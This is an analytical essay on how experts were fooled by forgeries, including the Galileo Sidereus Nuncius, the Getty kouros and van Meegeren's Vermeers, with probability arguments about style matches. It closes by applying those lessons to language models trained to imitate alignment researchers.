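His best evidence was a damaged capital L. In genuine copies the same broken piece of type appears on three pages, because the printers put it back in the case after each use and later picked it up again. If the New York copy was a set of proofs, the L could look whole on the first page, since it might have been damaged later in that page's run, but it would have to look broken on the other two. It looks whole on all three, which could not have happened if the pages were proofs printed with that piece of type. The 1964 facsimile also shows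 three whole Ls, presumably because the retoucher mended them.

The depth of the printing also suggested a forgery. A piece of type has a raised letter on a lower base, called the shoulder. The shoulder sometimes picks up ink and marks the page, but it is too low to press into the paper. In the New York copy, the shoulder marks were deeply pressed in. One would expect this from a plate made from a photograph, because such a plate reproduces every inked mark at the same height. Needham had earlier taken the deep printing as evidence that the book was genuine, because photographic facsimiles are usually flat.

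Needham had already seen the New York copy beside Columbia's when he first examined it in February 2008, and he noticed that their watermarks were consistently different. The difference could have meant forgery, but he guessed that the printer had used leftover paper for proofs, and he doubts that he ever seriously considered the other explanation. He now calls this "unconscious collaboration in forgery". His experience shows that having a genuine example to hand is not always enough, although Grete Ring had recognised Wacker's fake Van Goghs almost at once in a room full of real ones.

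### Why the first tests missed it

The team met again in Berlin in October 2012, with the Graz copy for comparison, and this time asked to take fibres from the suspect copy. Debora Mayer, a conservator at Harvard, identified them as cotton linters, the short fuzz left on cottonseed after the long fibres are removed. Nobody could separate linters from the seed before the nineteenth century. The Graz paper contained the plant-stem fibres expected from linen rags. Modern terminology may have confused the forger, since papermakers often call good cotton paper "rag" paper.

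X-ray fluorescence could not have revealed this, because it does not distinguish cotton from linen. The scientists repeated it on the New York copy after they knew the book was forged, and still got no proof. The New York paper had much less iron and calcium than the Graz paper and was more like twentieth-century paper, but this was only grounds for suspicion. Infrared spectra of the two papers looked very similar. Oliver Hahn, who led this work, concluded that materials can expose a forgery only if the forger used something too modern. If De Caro had used old blank sheets, the fibre test would have found nothing wrong either.

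In 2006 the team did not consider taking fibres from the paper, because nobody disputed that it was original. Removing even a little material from a supposedly unique book is a serious step, and the Coremans commission had less reason to hesitate over the false Vermeers, whose maker had already confessed. But the team's reasoning was circular, because they left the paper untested on the belief that it was original and then listed it among their reasons for believing the book was genuine. Wilding (2014), reviewing *A Galileo Forgery*, calls their explanation probably the most damning statement in the volume, and says that the purpose of the original science was "just to appear scientific". That is too harsh on Needham, who gathered information on more than eighty copies, but it is a reasonable criticism of the failure to sample the paper.

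The proof-copy theory also made the anomalies easy to excuse. The paper was unusually lumpy, had little or no gelatin coating, and came in both thick and thin sheets. The team decided that the printer had used cheap paper for proofs. Each rare early reading Needham found made the book seem more authentic to him. Some of the theory's predictions failed. One diagram of Jupiter's moons should have lacked a moon in the New York copy, but the moon was there. Needham wrote in 2011 that he had no convincing explanation, and did not pursue the question. He had also realised that the damaged L should appear in the New York copy, but he checked only low-resolution pictures, supposed that heavy ink was hiding the damage, and forgot to look at the book itself.

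By October 2012 the team was convinced again, this time that the book was a forgery, and some of the new evidence has the same weakness as the old. The paper conservators admit that once they knew the printing was false, "everything else began to look suspicious". They had thought the dirt on the pages was natural, but now they noticed that it was thickest over the signature and stopped in straight lines short of some page edges. They may well be right, but a reader who still believed in the book could explain away the dirt much more easily than the cotton linters or the self-repairing L.

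Nicholas Pickwoad, a bookbinding specialist who joined for the second study, found good evidence of the forgery in the sewing. The volume also contains genuine Galileo texts printed in 1655, whose binder had used waxed thread and skipped some sewing positions to save time. The *Sidereus Nuncius* had unwaxed thread through every position, and the paper beneath the thread was clean although the surrounding paper was grimy. Someone had therefore added it to an older set of pages. Wilding thinks this analysis alone would have cast deep doubt on the book, though he expects forgers to learn from it.

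Needham found the source of the signature by chance in an exhibition catalogue. Galileo had signed "Io Galileo Galilei" on documents for the Inquisition in 1633, when he was 69, ill and threatened with torture. The forger copied this signature onto a book from 1610, when Galileo was 46. The copy's close match to Galileo's genuine handwriting had helped convince Needham that it was authentic.

Several outsiders could have warned the team. In 2006 Gingerich had identified three forged copies of another rare Galileo book, the *Compasso*, and the conservator J. Franklin Mowery had studied two of them. Around 2009 a New York dealer had told Needham that De Caro was a somewhat dubious figure with a gift for finding the rarities that collectors wanted, but he took the remark back a few weeks later. Wilding blames the way Bredekamp formed the team, around a man who had already published his conclusion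 and without the dealers, collectors and librarians who heard the gossip. *La valeur du faux*, a French essay, more kindly describes the 2014 volume as self-criticism that shows a concern for scientific standards. Needham's chapters best fit that description. Bredekamp's own chapter is mostly about the forger's psychology, and proposes that the book was a secret duel with the specialists. Needham doubts that the forger was very clever, because only three weeks passed between Needham's first serious doubts and the proof.

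De Caro confessed to the forgery. He told *The New Yorker* that he had made the book in Argentina with a papermaker and a painter or art restorer. The team found his story incomplete and partly at odds with the physical evidence, and suspected that he had used *Galileo's O* to improve it. An Italian court sentenced him to seven years for the library thefts, but he had not stood trial for the forgeries when Wilding wrote his review.

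### A statue that looked new

Bredekamp's judgment of the forged Galileo's style agreed with the laboratory's first results, and both were wrong. By contrast, some very experienced people disliked the look of the Getty kouros while scientists were reporting that it was ancient.

Greek sculptors carved kouroi, statues of standing nude youths, in the seventh and sixth centuries BC. The Getty's kouros is 6 feet 8 inches tall and arrived from Switzerland in seven pieces in September 1983. According to the Los Angeles Times' *The Anatomy of a Controversy*, the museum bought it in January 1985, after scientific tests and most of the scholars it consulted supported its authenticity. Reports of the price range from more than $6 million to $12 million.

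Thomas Hoving, a former director of the Metropolitan Museum in New York, saw the kouros soon after it was uncrated. In Artnet News' *Artful Tom, a Memoir*, he says he knew "in the blink of an eye" that it was a fake, and told the curator not to pay for it. Hoving wrote this long afterwards, when the statue was notorious. He also thought the curator who had acquired it was shifty, so he may not have been judging by the marble alone.

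The J. Paul Getty Museum's *The Getty Kouros Colloquium* (1993) contains more careful accounts of first impressions. The archaeologist Evelyn Harrison saw the statue lying on its back in the basement in January 1985 and thought that "somehow it looked new". John Boardman of Oxford felt that no single feature was wrong but that the whole was awkward. The museum's conservator convinced him that science had shown the statue to be ancient, and he later wondered whether he had been "overpersuaded by scientific arguments" he could not adequately judge.

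According to Marion True, the Getty's curator of antiquities, the kouros has an odd mix of features. Its wig-like hair is closest to statues from the late seventh and early sixth centuries BC, its hands to one from the second quarter of the sixth century, and its feet to work from the third quarter. The marble comes from the island of Thasos but the style does not, and there was no real evidence that Thasos exported much marble at that date.

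### The crust on the marble

The geologist Stanley Margolis studied the statue's surface. The stone is dolomite, a mineral that contains calcium and magnesium. Over a very long time, the magnesium near the surface can wash out and leave a crust of calcite. Margolis reported a continuous calcite crust between 10 and 50 thousandths of a millimetre thick. Scientists thought nobody could produce such a crust artificially, so the museum took it as proof of age. The Los Angeles Times (1987) called the crust the principal feature in the analysis.

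Both parts of the argument failed. Around 1990, according to Trafficking Culture's *Getty Kouros*, researchers established that people could remove magnesium from dolomite artificially. Further tests then showed that the crust was mostly calcium oxalate, not calcite. Calcium oxalate forms when oxalic acid reacts with the stone. Lichens produce this acid, but artists and forgers also use it to clean stone. Norbert Baer, a professor of conservation at New York University, found it difficult to understand how the original X-ray analysis could have confirmed calcite.

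The new finding didn't show that the statue was modern, since lichens may have grown on it in antiquity. Jerry Podany, the museum's conservator, and his colleagues tried more than 200 ways of producing a similar crust, using acids, soils, clays and substances from plants and animals. Some of the results looked right to the naked eye, but none had the same complicated structure under high magnification. This is modest evidence that the crust is natural. But after a first trial, the team gave up on recipes that were too exotic, expensive or slow, and a forger hoping for millions of dollars might have been more patient. Baer wanted measurements of how fast such crusts grow, and proof that nobody could speed up their growth.

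Radiocarbon dating gave the crust an age of several thousand years, but the Getty's scientists also got ages of several thousand years for crusts they had just made with oxalic acid. The method dates the carbon, and nobody knew where the carbon in the crust had come from. Testing samples of known age showed the scientists that an old date was very weak evidence that the crust was ancient.

### False letters and a fake torso

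The sellers said the statue had belonged to Jean Lauffenburger, a doctor in Geneva, since the 1930s, and supplied photocopies of letters as evidence. When the museum asked for the originals, it was told they had disappeared. One letter, supposedly from the German scholar Ernst Langlotz, was dated 1952 but had a postal code that did not exist until 1972. Looting Matters (2008) adds that a letterhead from 1955 included a bank account that was not opened until 1963.

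The letters are certainly forgeries, but they don't prove that the statue is fake, because someone selling a genuine, recently looted kouros would also have needed forged letters. Discovering the forgery mainly left the statue with no known history before 1983.

In April 1990 the London scholar Jeffrey Spier told True about a small marble torso in Basel that was undoubtedly fake and looked disturbingly like the kouros, especially in the sloping shoulders and the hands. According to market gossip, one sculptor had carved both from the same block. The Getty bought the torso to study it and took the kouros off display.

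True writes that the museum now reversed its approach and tried to prove its own statue a fake. The attempt failed. The torso's marble was also from Thasos, but not from the same block and probably not from the same quarry. The torso had power-tool marks and a surface produced by a simple acid bath, while the kouros had neither. These results are better evidence than the Berlin team's first ones, because the Getty's staff were looking for a fault and had a real forgery to compare with the kouros. The results ruled out the rumour that both pieces came from one block, but a more skilful forger could still have carved the kouros.

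### The Athens meeting

In May 1992 the Getty sent the kouros to Athens for a meeting of experts, who could compare it with genuine statues in nearby museums. The Art Newspaper's *The Getty Kouros* (1992) reports that the meeting ended without a consensus. None of the Greek scholars present thought the statue was genuine, and most of the others were uneasy.

Some of the doubters relied heavily on their feelings. Georgios Dontas began with the unfavourable impression that the statue makes at first glance, and Angelos Delivorrias tried to explain his "intuitive repulsion". Ismini Trianti, a curator at the Acropolis Museum, argued more specifically that the sculptor had assembled the figure from four known kouroi, taking the shoulders and hands from one and virtually copying the feet of another. She also noticed that the left ear is oblong and the right ear round.

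Brunilde Ridgway, an American specialist in Greek sculpture, answered that the doubters had made the statue impossible to defend, because they attributed details that matched a genuine kouros to copying and details that matched nothing to the forger's mistakes. Admirers of forgeries have often reasoned the same way in favor of a work, treating both resemblances and oddities as signs of the master. Ridgway also pointed out that excavated statues can mix early and late features, and that scholars had at first suspected even the famous kouros from Anavyssos.

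Boardman had tested his unease by looking through pictures of authentic kouroi and asking how he would react if each appeared on the market without documents. Several would have made him uneasy too. Unease was therefore not a reliable sign of forgery, even in someone with his experience, and he refused to condemn the statue on that basis.

Sculptors disagreed too. Peter Rockwell, a sculptor working in Rome, thought that the carver had worked on the figure while it lay flat, had opened the gaps beside the arms without a drill, and had struck the stone at a steep angle, as Archaic sculptors did. A modern carver would need radical retraining to do this. Stelios Triantis, a sculptor at the National Museum in Athens, found the few surviving tool marks inconsistent with Archaic habits, because no carver of kouroi would have hollowed out the marble with such a fine point.

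Two scholars had tried to make the study of form more exact. Eleanor Guralnick compared the statue's measurements with those of 25 other kouroi and found it well within the normal range. But she had been publishing such measurements since 1968, and a forger could also have measured a statue or a cast. Ilse Kleemann noted that the left foot bends slightly, so that its front part points straight ahead. She found this bend in most known kouroi and described it in a 1984 book. The statue had reached Malibu a year earlier, so a forger could not have learned of the bend from her. But a forger who carefully copied a real foot might have reproduced it without understanding it, as Trianti's theory would suggest. Ridgway replied that Kleemann had shown the statue's feet to be positioned differently from those of the supposed model.

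Doubts about the kouros have since grown, although no one has found a decisive flaw like the one Wilding and Needham found in the Galileo. For years the Getty labeled the statue "Greek, about 530 B.C., or modern forgery". It left the kouros out when it rearranged its antiquities in 2018. In *Five Must-See Artworks at the Renovated Getty Villa*, the museum's director, Timothy Potts, explained, "It's fake, so it's not helpful to show it along with authentic material". He was more careful when speaking to the critic Christopher Knight. According to Knight, quoted in Looting Matters (2018), Potts said that the museum had not definitively determined the statue to be a fake, that the old label still stood, and that scholarly opinion now leaned against the statue's authenticity. Visitors could still see it by appointment.

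## What the cases share and where they differ

The last column of the table covers the time from when a specialist or buyer first accepted the work to the appearance of the evidence that persuaded most specialists it was a forgery.

| Work | What the experts relied on | What the forger had prepared for | What exposed it | How long it took |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Meegeren's *Emmaus* | The picture's look and feeling, and Bredius's reputation | Alcohol test, cracks, old canvas, Vermeer's blue | His confession, then resin and other laboratory evidence | Nearly 8 years |
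| Beltracchi's *Red Picture with Horses* | Style, a title in a catalogue, a label | X-rays, dirt, questions about provenance | Titanium white of a kind not yet made in 1914 | About 16 months |
| Ireland's Shakespeare papers | Fine language, old paper, the number of documents | Paper, watermarks, brown ink | Malone's study of spelling, dates and handwriting | About 15 months |
| Michel's "Haydn" sonatas | The music and its match with Haydn's catalogue | The opening bars, an old copyist's hand, library marks | Modern punctuation and rests, and Michel's own handwriting | Less than a year |
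| Hofmann's Dickinson poem | Handwriting, paper, pencil, subject | The same four features | A collector's memory and a 1986 photograph | Months after the 1997 sale |
| The forged Galileo | The drawings, early misprints, tests of ink and paper | Old binding, plausible watermarks, ink with no modern elements | Faults copied from a 1964 facsimile, then cotton fibres | About 7 years |
| The Getty kouros | The crust on the marble, and style | Unknown, if there was a forger | Nothing conclusive | Unsettled after 40 years |

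The experts mostly relied on features the forger had worked on. Hofmann's poem is the clearest example, because he had prepared everything Lombardo checked before the sale. A large reference set did not prevent this, because published research on a poet's handwriting helps a careful forger as well as an expert.

Laboratory work came first in only one of the six exposures, Beltracchi's. Evidence about the forger's own life also mattered. Hyperallergic's *Every Dealer’s Nightmare* says that the dispute over Otto Wacker's Van Goghs was settled only when police found unfinished pictures in his studio. The dispute wasn't fully settled, since a scholar still accepted one of Wacker's Van Goghs as genuine in 1996, but the unfinished pictures are hard to explain innocently.

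The delays are a poor guide to how hard the forgeries were to detect. Needham needed only about twenty minutes with a genuine Galileo for comparison, and the investigator who questioned the Jägers family needed two days. Most of the delay occurred because nobody with access to the right evidence had a reason to look at it. The kouros is different because specialists have studied it for decades and still cannot prove whether it is genuine.

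### What a style match is worth

A style match is good evidence that a work is genuine if genuine works match much more often than other works do. An example with invented figures shows how much that difference depends on where the other works come from.

Suppose owners offer 1,000 newly found works as a master's, and the odds that any one is genuine are 1 to 4. Then 200 are genuine and 800 are not. Of the genuine works, 190 (95%) match the master's style.

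Now suppose that the other 800 are innocent misattributions, such as a pupil's pictures credited to the master, and that none were made to deceive. Only 5% of them, or 40 works, match. Of the 230 works that match, 190 are genuine. A match therefore raises the chance that a work is genuine from 20% to 83%, so a connoisseur who trusts it will usually be right.

If the other 800 are forgeries, their makers were trying to match the style, and perhaps 80% of the forgeries do. Those 640 forgeries match along with the same 190 genuine works, so a match raises the chance that a work is genuine only to 23%. The connoisseur recognises genuine works as well as before, but a match is now almost useless as evidence.

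The general rule is:

odds after a match = odds before × (share of genuine works that match ÷ share of other works that match)

The ratio in brackets is 0.95 ÷ 0.05 = 19 for the misattributions, but only 0.95 ÷ 0.80 ≈ 1.2 for the forgeries. At a ratio of 1, a match would be useless as evidence.

Real finds include both innocent misattributions and forgeries, and even a small share of forgeries can make a match much less reliable. If 600 of the 800 are innocent misattributions and 200 are forgeries, then 30 misattributions and 160 forgeries match, and a matching work has a 50% chance of being genuine. Forgeries account for most of the false matches, though they are only a fifth of all the finds.

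A test of materials helps a lot, even when all 800 are forgeries. Suppose that 98% of genuine works pass, the rest failing because of later repairs, and that 20% of forgeries pass. Then about 186 of the 190 matching genuine works and 128 of the 640 matching forgeries pass, so the chance that a matching work is genuine rises from 23% to about 59% if it passes. If it fails, the chance is less than 1%.

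This calculation assumes that forgers who match the style are no better than other forgers at passing the material test. That may be too optimistic, because a forger who is careful about style may also be careful about pigments. If 40% of the matching forgeries pass, the chance reaches only 42%. Asking a second connoisseur helps even less, because anyone who judges by the same features, however distinguished, will accept nearly the same 640 forgeries.

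Nobody knows what percentage of forgeries would match an artist's style, and experts can badly underestimate it. In 1984 three young men with no artistic training carved a stone head with an electric drill and dropped it into a canal in Leghorn, Italy. A museum curator had the canal dragged, and critics hailed this head and two others as works by Modigliani. One admirer, Enzo Carli, is quoted in the London Review of Books as saying that "a fake would not have these qualities" because it would be more finished and more studied. Carli was assuming that very few forgeries would match, and he had no good way of knowing. The critic Federico Zeri was not fooled and called the heads horrors. The three men later carved another one on live television.

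The starting odds that a work is genuine also matter, and for a new Vermeer they should have been low. The New York Review of Books counts thirty-something known paintings and documentary references to at most ten more. Six new Vermeers in about six years should have worried the buyers, whatever the pictures looked like. Exposed forgeries can also make people more suspicious of genuine finds. caa.reviews describes scholars, with the van Meegeren scandal still in mind, debating a tiny picture attributed to Vermeer that was on public view for the first time in half a century.

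### What a mismatch can show

A match in something a forger can copy, such as a brushstroke, cannot confirm an attribution, but a clear mismatch can refute one. A pigment too late for the supposed date, like Beltracchi's titanium white, rules out that date however well everything else fits. A mismatch in style is less conclusive, because artists change how they work.

Haydn's stormy Sonata in C minor is genuine but unlike most of his earlier keyboard music. Reece contrasts it with a principle that the musicologist Guido Adler stated in 1911, that a style develops in a calm and steady ascent and does not simply appear "like Athena from the head of Zeus". A scholar who applied this principle strictly to an anonymous copy of the sonata would have had to doubt that Haydn wrote it. We know that he did because his own unfinished manuscript survives.

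Suppose the artist in the invented figures changes style a great deal, so that 30% of the genuine works don't match the usual style. Forgers stay close to the famous works, so only 20% of forgeries fail to match. Among 200 genuine works and 800 forgeries, 60 genuine works and 160 forgeries don't match. A work that doesn't match then has a 27% chance of being genuine, slightly higher than the 20% for all the works, because forgeries match the usual style more often than genuine works do. According to a story in the London Review of Books, Picasso once rejected a canvas as a forgery although a friend had watched him working on it, and explained that he sometimes painted fake Picassos.

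Even with these figures, an untypical work is probably a forgery. But critics cannot exclude a work merely because it is unlike the master's other works. They need to show that the master's work was consistent in the respect where this one differs, or that nobody at the time could have produced the unusual feature.

Malone found no extra *e* in 47 of Queen Elizabeth's uses of *and*, *to* and *be*. If she had added the letter 6% of the time, choosing separately for each word, he would still have had about a 5% chance of finding none. His count therefore makes a regular habit like the one in the forged letter very unlikely, but it does not rule out an occasional *ande*.

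Malone had not seen *ande* in other people's documents either. This strengthened his case, because the Queen could have changed her spelling in the twenty years or so between his samples and the supposed letter, but she was unlikely to adopt a spelling that nobody around her used.

### How accepted forgeries change the standard

Specialists learn a master's style from the works they accept as genuine, so an accepted forgery can change what they think the style is. Nelson Goodman makes this argument in *Languages of Art* (1968). *Arte y autenticidad*, a Spanish translation of the relevant chapter, begins with Rembrandt's *Lucretia* and a copy that a viewer cannot tell apart from it by looking.

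Goodman thinks it still matters which picture is the original, because knowing this can train the viewer to see a difference later. People learn to tell identical twins apart by looking at them once they've been told which is Joe and which is Jim. Similarly, a person learning to tell Rembrandts from other paintings needs plenty of examples and needs to know which are Rembrandts. An expert who has accepted a forgery is learning from a mislabeled example.

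An expert who saw the *Emmaus* in 1937 had to decide whether one unfamiliar picture was enough like the known Vermeers. Each van Meegeren that specialists accepted as a Vermeer changed the standard for judging the next, and Goodman thinks this made further mistakes inevitable. The dealer Hoogendijk likewise said that "we all slid downwards" from the *Emmaus* to *The Blessing of Jacob* to *The Washing of the Feet*.

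Suppose the reference set in the invented example contains so many of one forger's works that 95% of that forger's new pictures match, the same share as for genuine works. The ratio is then 1, and a match leaves the chance unchanged at 20%.

"Inevitable" is a little too strong, since Willy Auping saw at once that *The Washing of the Feet* was bad. Goodman's argument also explains a run of forgeries better than it explains the first success, because Bredius had no earlier religious forgeries by van Meegeren to mislead him when he accepted the *Emmaus*.

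Goodman uses the same idea to explain why the forgeries later looked so obvious. By then, people could compare a doubtful picture with two groups, the Vermeers with the fakes removed and the known van Meegerens. He credits this comparison, rather than a rapid improvement in eyesight or taste, with letting an amateur see more than an expert had twenty years earlier. He thinks that even a few known van Meegerens would have saved the earlier experts from their mistakes.

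Other cases support Goodman, since specialists identified both Michel and Hofmann partly by comparing several documents from the same source. But one person's known forgeries may not help much in detecting another's. Goodman warns that an amateur who cleverly spots a van Meegeren may still mistake a picture from a quite inferior school for a Vermeer.

Irvin (2007), in *Forgery and the Corruption of Aesthetic Understanding*, argues that forgeries distort people's understanding of more than the artist whose name the forger used. Van Meegeren forged both Vermeer and Pieter de Hooch, and traces of his own manner could make the two seem to have more in common than they did. Removing the fakes from museums does not correct the ideas people formed from them. Someone who concluded from the *Emmaus* that Vermeer studied in Italy might still believe it after forgetting where the idea came from. Irvin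 therefore recommends that scholars keep studying exposed forgeries beside genuine works, to find other misconceptions the forgeries caused.

### Why forgeries come to look dated

In *On forgeries* (1941), the connoisseur Max Friedländer gave a different explanation for why forgeries stop deceiving people. He thought forgers imitate the master as their own period sees him. Their contemporaries see him the same way, so they notice nothing odd. A later generation sees the master differently, and the forgery begins to look like a product of the forger's own time.

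Van Meegeren's biographer Jonathan Lopez thinks that this period flavour also helps forgeries to sell. He says, in a passage reprinted in *Finding the present in the past*, that a forgery has to include some of the aesthetic prejudices of the moment to appeal to the people it is meant to trick. Irvin's example is the deep-set, hollow eyes in the *Emmaus*, which look more like those in photographs of 1930s celebrities than those in Vermeer's portraits. Irvin suggests that such features made critics admire the picture more. That is plausible for many of the visitors to Rotterdam, but less so for Bredius, who was in his eighties and had formed his taste long before the 1930s.

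Holman finds the same thing in music. The violinist Fritz Kreisler passed off his own pieces as works by old composers until he confessed in 1935, and Holman thinks they now sound like salon music from the years before the First World War. The "Albinoni" Adagio, which Remo Giazotto published in 1958, reminds Holman of 1950s film music. A reviewer in Studio International (1967) describes an author who printed a picture of an undoubted forgery as a genuine work. The reviewer says the forgery is obvious to modern eyes, and that the author missed it because it was only a few years old when he wrote.

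These examples are weaker evidence than they look, because people who notice the 1930s in the *Emmaus* generally already know that van Meegeren painted it then. Holman also concedes that more than a century of research has made musical fakes easier to spot. Timing can help to separate Goodman's explanation from Friedländer's. If Goodman is right, forgeries should become easy to recognise as soon as people can compare them with other known forgeries by the same hand, whereas if Friedländer is right, people may have to wait until taste has changed. Richardson called van Meegeren's later fakes blatant in 1950, only five years after the confession, which fits Goodman better. The forgery in Studio International fits Friedländer better, since the reviewer doesn't mention other works by the same forger.

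Some forgeries seem to take a very long time to look dated, as the long acceptance of Wacker's *The Plain at Auvers* suggests. Even when Friedländer's explanation holds, it is little help to someone deciding whether to buy a picture now, because the buyer shares the assumptions of today's forgers. The London Review of Books suggests that critics in the 1930s might have been better at spotting some of the forgeries that deceive people now.

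### The forgeries nobody has caught

All of these patterns come from forgeries that somebody exposed. Time's *Brilliant, But Not For Real* says forging brings no fame, "only the notoriety of failure". Reinhold Vasters, a German goldsmith, made many "Renaissance" cups and jewels in the nineteenth century. An essay in The New York Review of Books calls him that century's most productive art faker, then corrects this to the most productive "yet unmasked".

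The known cases are misleading in two opposite ways. They leave out forgeries that still hang in museums as genuine works. Beltracchi's titanium white and Ireland's *ande* therefore don't show that forgers always make a mistake, since a forger who made no detectable mistake would not be among the known cases. They also leave out most of the forgeries that a dealer or curator rejected on sight, so they make connoisseurs look worse than they are.

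Nobody knows how large either group is. The London Review of Books mentions estimates of more than three thousand fake Modiglianis in private American collections, but says the number is a guess. A collector who discovers a forgery loses money and prestige, and CounterPunch's *Art Forgeries (and Other Mistaken Identities)* (2022) says there is little incentive to identify forgeries once they have entered major collections. The British Museum was unusually open when it exhibited fakes, many of them from its own collections, and The New York Review of Books praised its frankness.

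Connoisseurs have also made attributions by eye that hidden signatures or other documents later confirmed, as the historian Peter Burke (2025) mentions. For example, Wilhelm Bode was right about a Dürer, and the Italian scholar Roberto Longhi was right that Simone Peterzano had trained Caravaggio. But these are a selected sample too, because people forget the guesses that nothing ever confirms. Burke quotes Friedländer's own remark that intuition "is to be believed and disbelieved", and recommends treating a connoisseur's conclusions as hypotheses to be checked by other means.

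A fairer way to measure connoisseurs would be to collect many of their judgments before the answers are known and count how many were right. Seventeenth-century collectors tried something like this as a game. Cardinal Leopoldo de' Medici challenged the Florentine scholar Filippo Baldinucci to attribute 200 drawings, and Charles I of England tested the artist Inigo Jones with unlabelled paintings. If none of the works were forgeries, a perfect score would have shown only that the connoisseur could tell one artist's work from another's, not how often a forger could deceive him. To measure that, the collector would have had to include forgeries, and he could only have used ones he already knew about.

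## What the forgeries imply about AI models that imitate researchers

Some people who worry about advanced AI want to use emulated researchers to speed up alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. Ideally, they would scan the minds of the best alignment researchers and run thousands of fast copies. Nobody can do that yet, so they suggest a simpler substitute, which is to fine-tune the best available language model on everything a researcher has written, and to do so again whenever a better model comes out. Fine-tuning means further training a finished model on a smaller set of texts. An early version of the proposal named the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small Californian non-profit, as a group worth copying.

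*Why there is still one instance of Eliezer Yudkowsky* makes a similar proposal for Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder. Its author imagines hundreds of virtual alignment researchers working in teams, and a digital Yudkowsky running millions of tests on a new AI model. The suggested method is even simpler than fine-tuning, since the user only gives a leading large language model (LLM) the person's writings and a clever prompt, and "the LLM starts thinking like the person".

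One reader, who often asks a model to comment on drafts as Yudkowsky would, said that the comments lack the unusual insight of Yudkowsky's own. Another objected that such a model would still have the ordinary faults of language models, such as making things up and getting distracted. But a supporter who runs a model on about 8 megabytes of their own text finds some of its answers surprisingly good. These informal impressions conflict, as the experts' impressions of Wacker's Van Goghs did.

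*Alignment as uploading with more steps* describes a more ambitious version, in which the learning program also gets recordings of the person's brain activity. It presents generalisation as the main bottleneck, meaning whether an imitation that is accurate on familiar tasks stays accurate on new ones. Research consists largely of new tasks, so the version without brain recordings has the same problem and less data to help solve it.

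### The argument from forgery

The forgery cases suggest an argument against inferring shared judgment from shared style:

1. Training or prompting a model to imitate a researcher favours output that resembles the researcher's writings.
2. A process that favours resemblance can often produce it without producing the researcher's judgment.
3. Resemblance is strong evidence of shared judgment only if models without that judgment seldom achieve it.
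4. So an emulated researcher's resemblance to the real one on the page is weak evidence that it would make the same research choices.

Premise 1 follows from how fine-tuning works. The model predicts each next word in the researcher's writing and is adjusted to make the words the researcher actually wrote more likely. Most of those words depend on grammar, subject matter and habits of phrase. Suppose one 20-word sentence in a 5,000-word paper explains why its author abandoned an obvious approach. That sentence is 0.4% of the text, so a model could predict the paper very well on average and still get the decision wrong. Prompting doesn't adjust the model, but a user who keeps rewording the prompt until the answers sound right is also selecting for resemblance.

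The forgeries bear on premise 2. Van Meegeren, Michel and Hofmann satisfied leading specialists by matching what those specialists knew how to look for. Their cases show that a skilled human imitator can do this, but not how often a language model does. If models without the researcher's judgment match nearly as often as models with it, a match is as weak as evidence of that judgment as it was in the earlier probability example. Only experiments on models can show how often models without that judgment match.

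The argument doesn't settle whether a model can learn a researcher's judgment from their writings. A model that could predict what a researcher would write about any new problem, including which approaches they would reject, would share their judgment for practical purposes. But a reader can't conclude that a model can do this just because its answers sound right.

### Where the comparison breaks down

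The lessons about materials and provenance carry over to emulated researchers much less directly than the lesson about style. Buyers of the *Emmaus* wanted to know who had painted it, and a modern resin could help answer that. Everyone already knows that an emulated researcher is a model. The question is whether it would choose a problem as the particular researcher would, and no pigment or postal code can show that. Shared judgment is also a matter of degree, whereas the question of whether Vermeer painted the *Emmaus* has a yes-or-no answer. A model's judgments might match a researcher's about experiments but not about theory.

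An imitation can mislead experts even when nobody intends to deceive them. Hofmann chose pencil and the right notepaper because he expected buyers to check them. Training a model involves no such plan, but it favours resemblance, and that is enough. An honest pupil's picture can pass for the master's too. The lack of deceit does help in one way, because an honest developer can publish the training texts and let other people examine the model, whereas Michel refused to let anyone see his manuscript.

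A supporter might not care whose judgment a model has, as long as its work is good, much as Landon wanted Michel to write more sonatas. AI systems already do alignment research without imitating anyone in particular. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* describes nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 set to develop and test alignment ideas, each with its own workspace and access to a shared forum. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, writing on the company's alignment blog in August 2026, describe similar systems that proposed training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy. The best methods significantly reduced the failures, and also worked on a benchmark kept back for testing and on models up to 4.7 times larger than the original.

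*Work Agents* (2026) distinguishes professional competence, the quality of a system's work, from personal fidelity, how well the system represents a particular person's judgment. Two competent analysts can draw different conclusions from the same records because they make different assumptions. Anthropic's systems need competence, but an emulated researcher also needs fidelity, because without it there is no reason to attach the researcher's name.

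Fidelity matters most when nobody can check the work quickly. Benchmarks can be used to score a training method, but not to decide which of ten research programmes deserves the next five years. People ask a respected researcher such questions because they trust that person's record. If they give a model's answer extra weight because it has Yudkowsky's name on it, it matters whether he would agree. This matters even more with hundreds of copies, since copies of one model will tend to make the same mistakes. If 300 copies dismiss an idea, that is little more evidence against it than one copy's dismissal, just as the scholars who followed Bredius added little to his opinion of the *Emmaus*.

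The comparison may also understate what a model can learn from papers beyond turns of phrase, since they often explain why a problem matters and why the author prefers one method to another. A painting's surface also preserves some evidence of how the painter worked. But paintings and papers both leave out a lot, and a ten-page paper can be the product of years of thought. *Preparing for AI assisted alignment research we need data* supports training models to imitate alignment researchers, but concedes that published documents offer little insight into the step-by-step process of research.

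Its author therefore suggests that researchers save the editing history of their documents, record their screens and meetings, and sometimes explain their thinking aloud. Neel Nanda, a researcher who has recorded himself working on a toy problem, estimated that narrating his work would make it take 10–20% longer. Records like these might supply some of what published papers omit. A model trained only on finished papers lacks that information, much as van Meegeren couldn't see how Vermeer had built up the paint.

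### Copying a writer's voice

*Artificial intelligence and the limits of the humanities* (2023) describes an early experiment in which a team trained GPT-3, an older language model, on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's writings and put ten philosophical questions to both him and the model. Participants saw Dennett's answer alongside four from the model and tried to pick out his. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time. People with no background in philosophy did about that well, and 25 experts on Dennett's work succeeded 51% of the time. Expertise helped, but the experts still chose one of the model's answers about half the time. Their mistakes show that the model's answers were plausible, but don't show that Dennett would have agreed with them.

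Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon tested style much more thoroughly in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025). They recruited 28 writers from leading American creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the manner of 50 award-winning authors, including Han Kang and Salman Rushdie. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini did the same task. The writers and 516 college-educated general readers then compared human and AI passages without knowing which was which.

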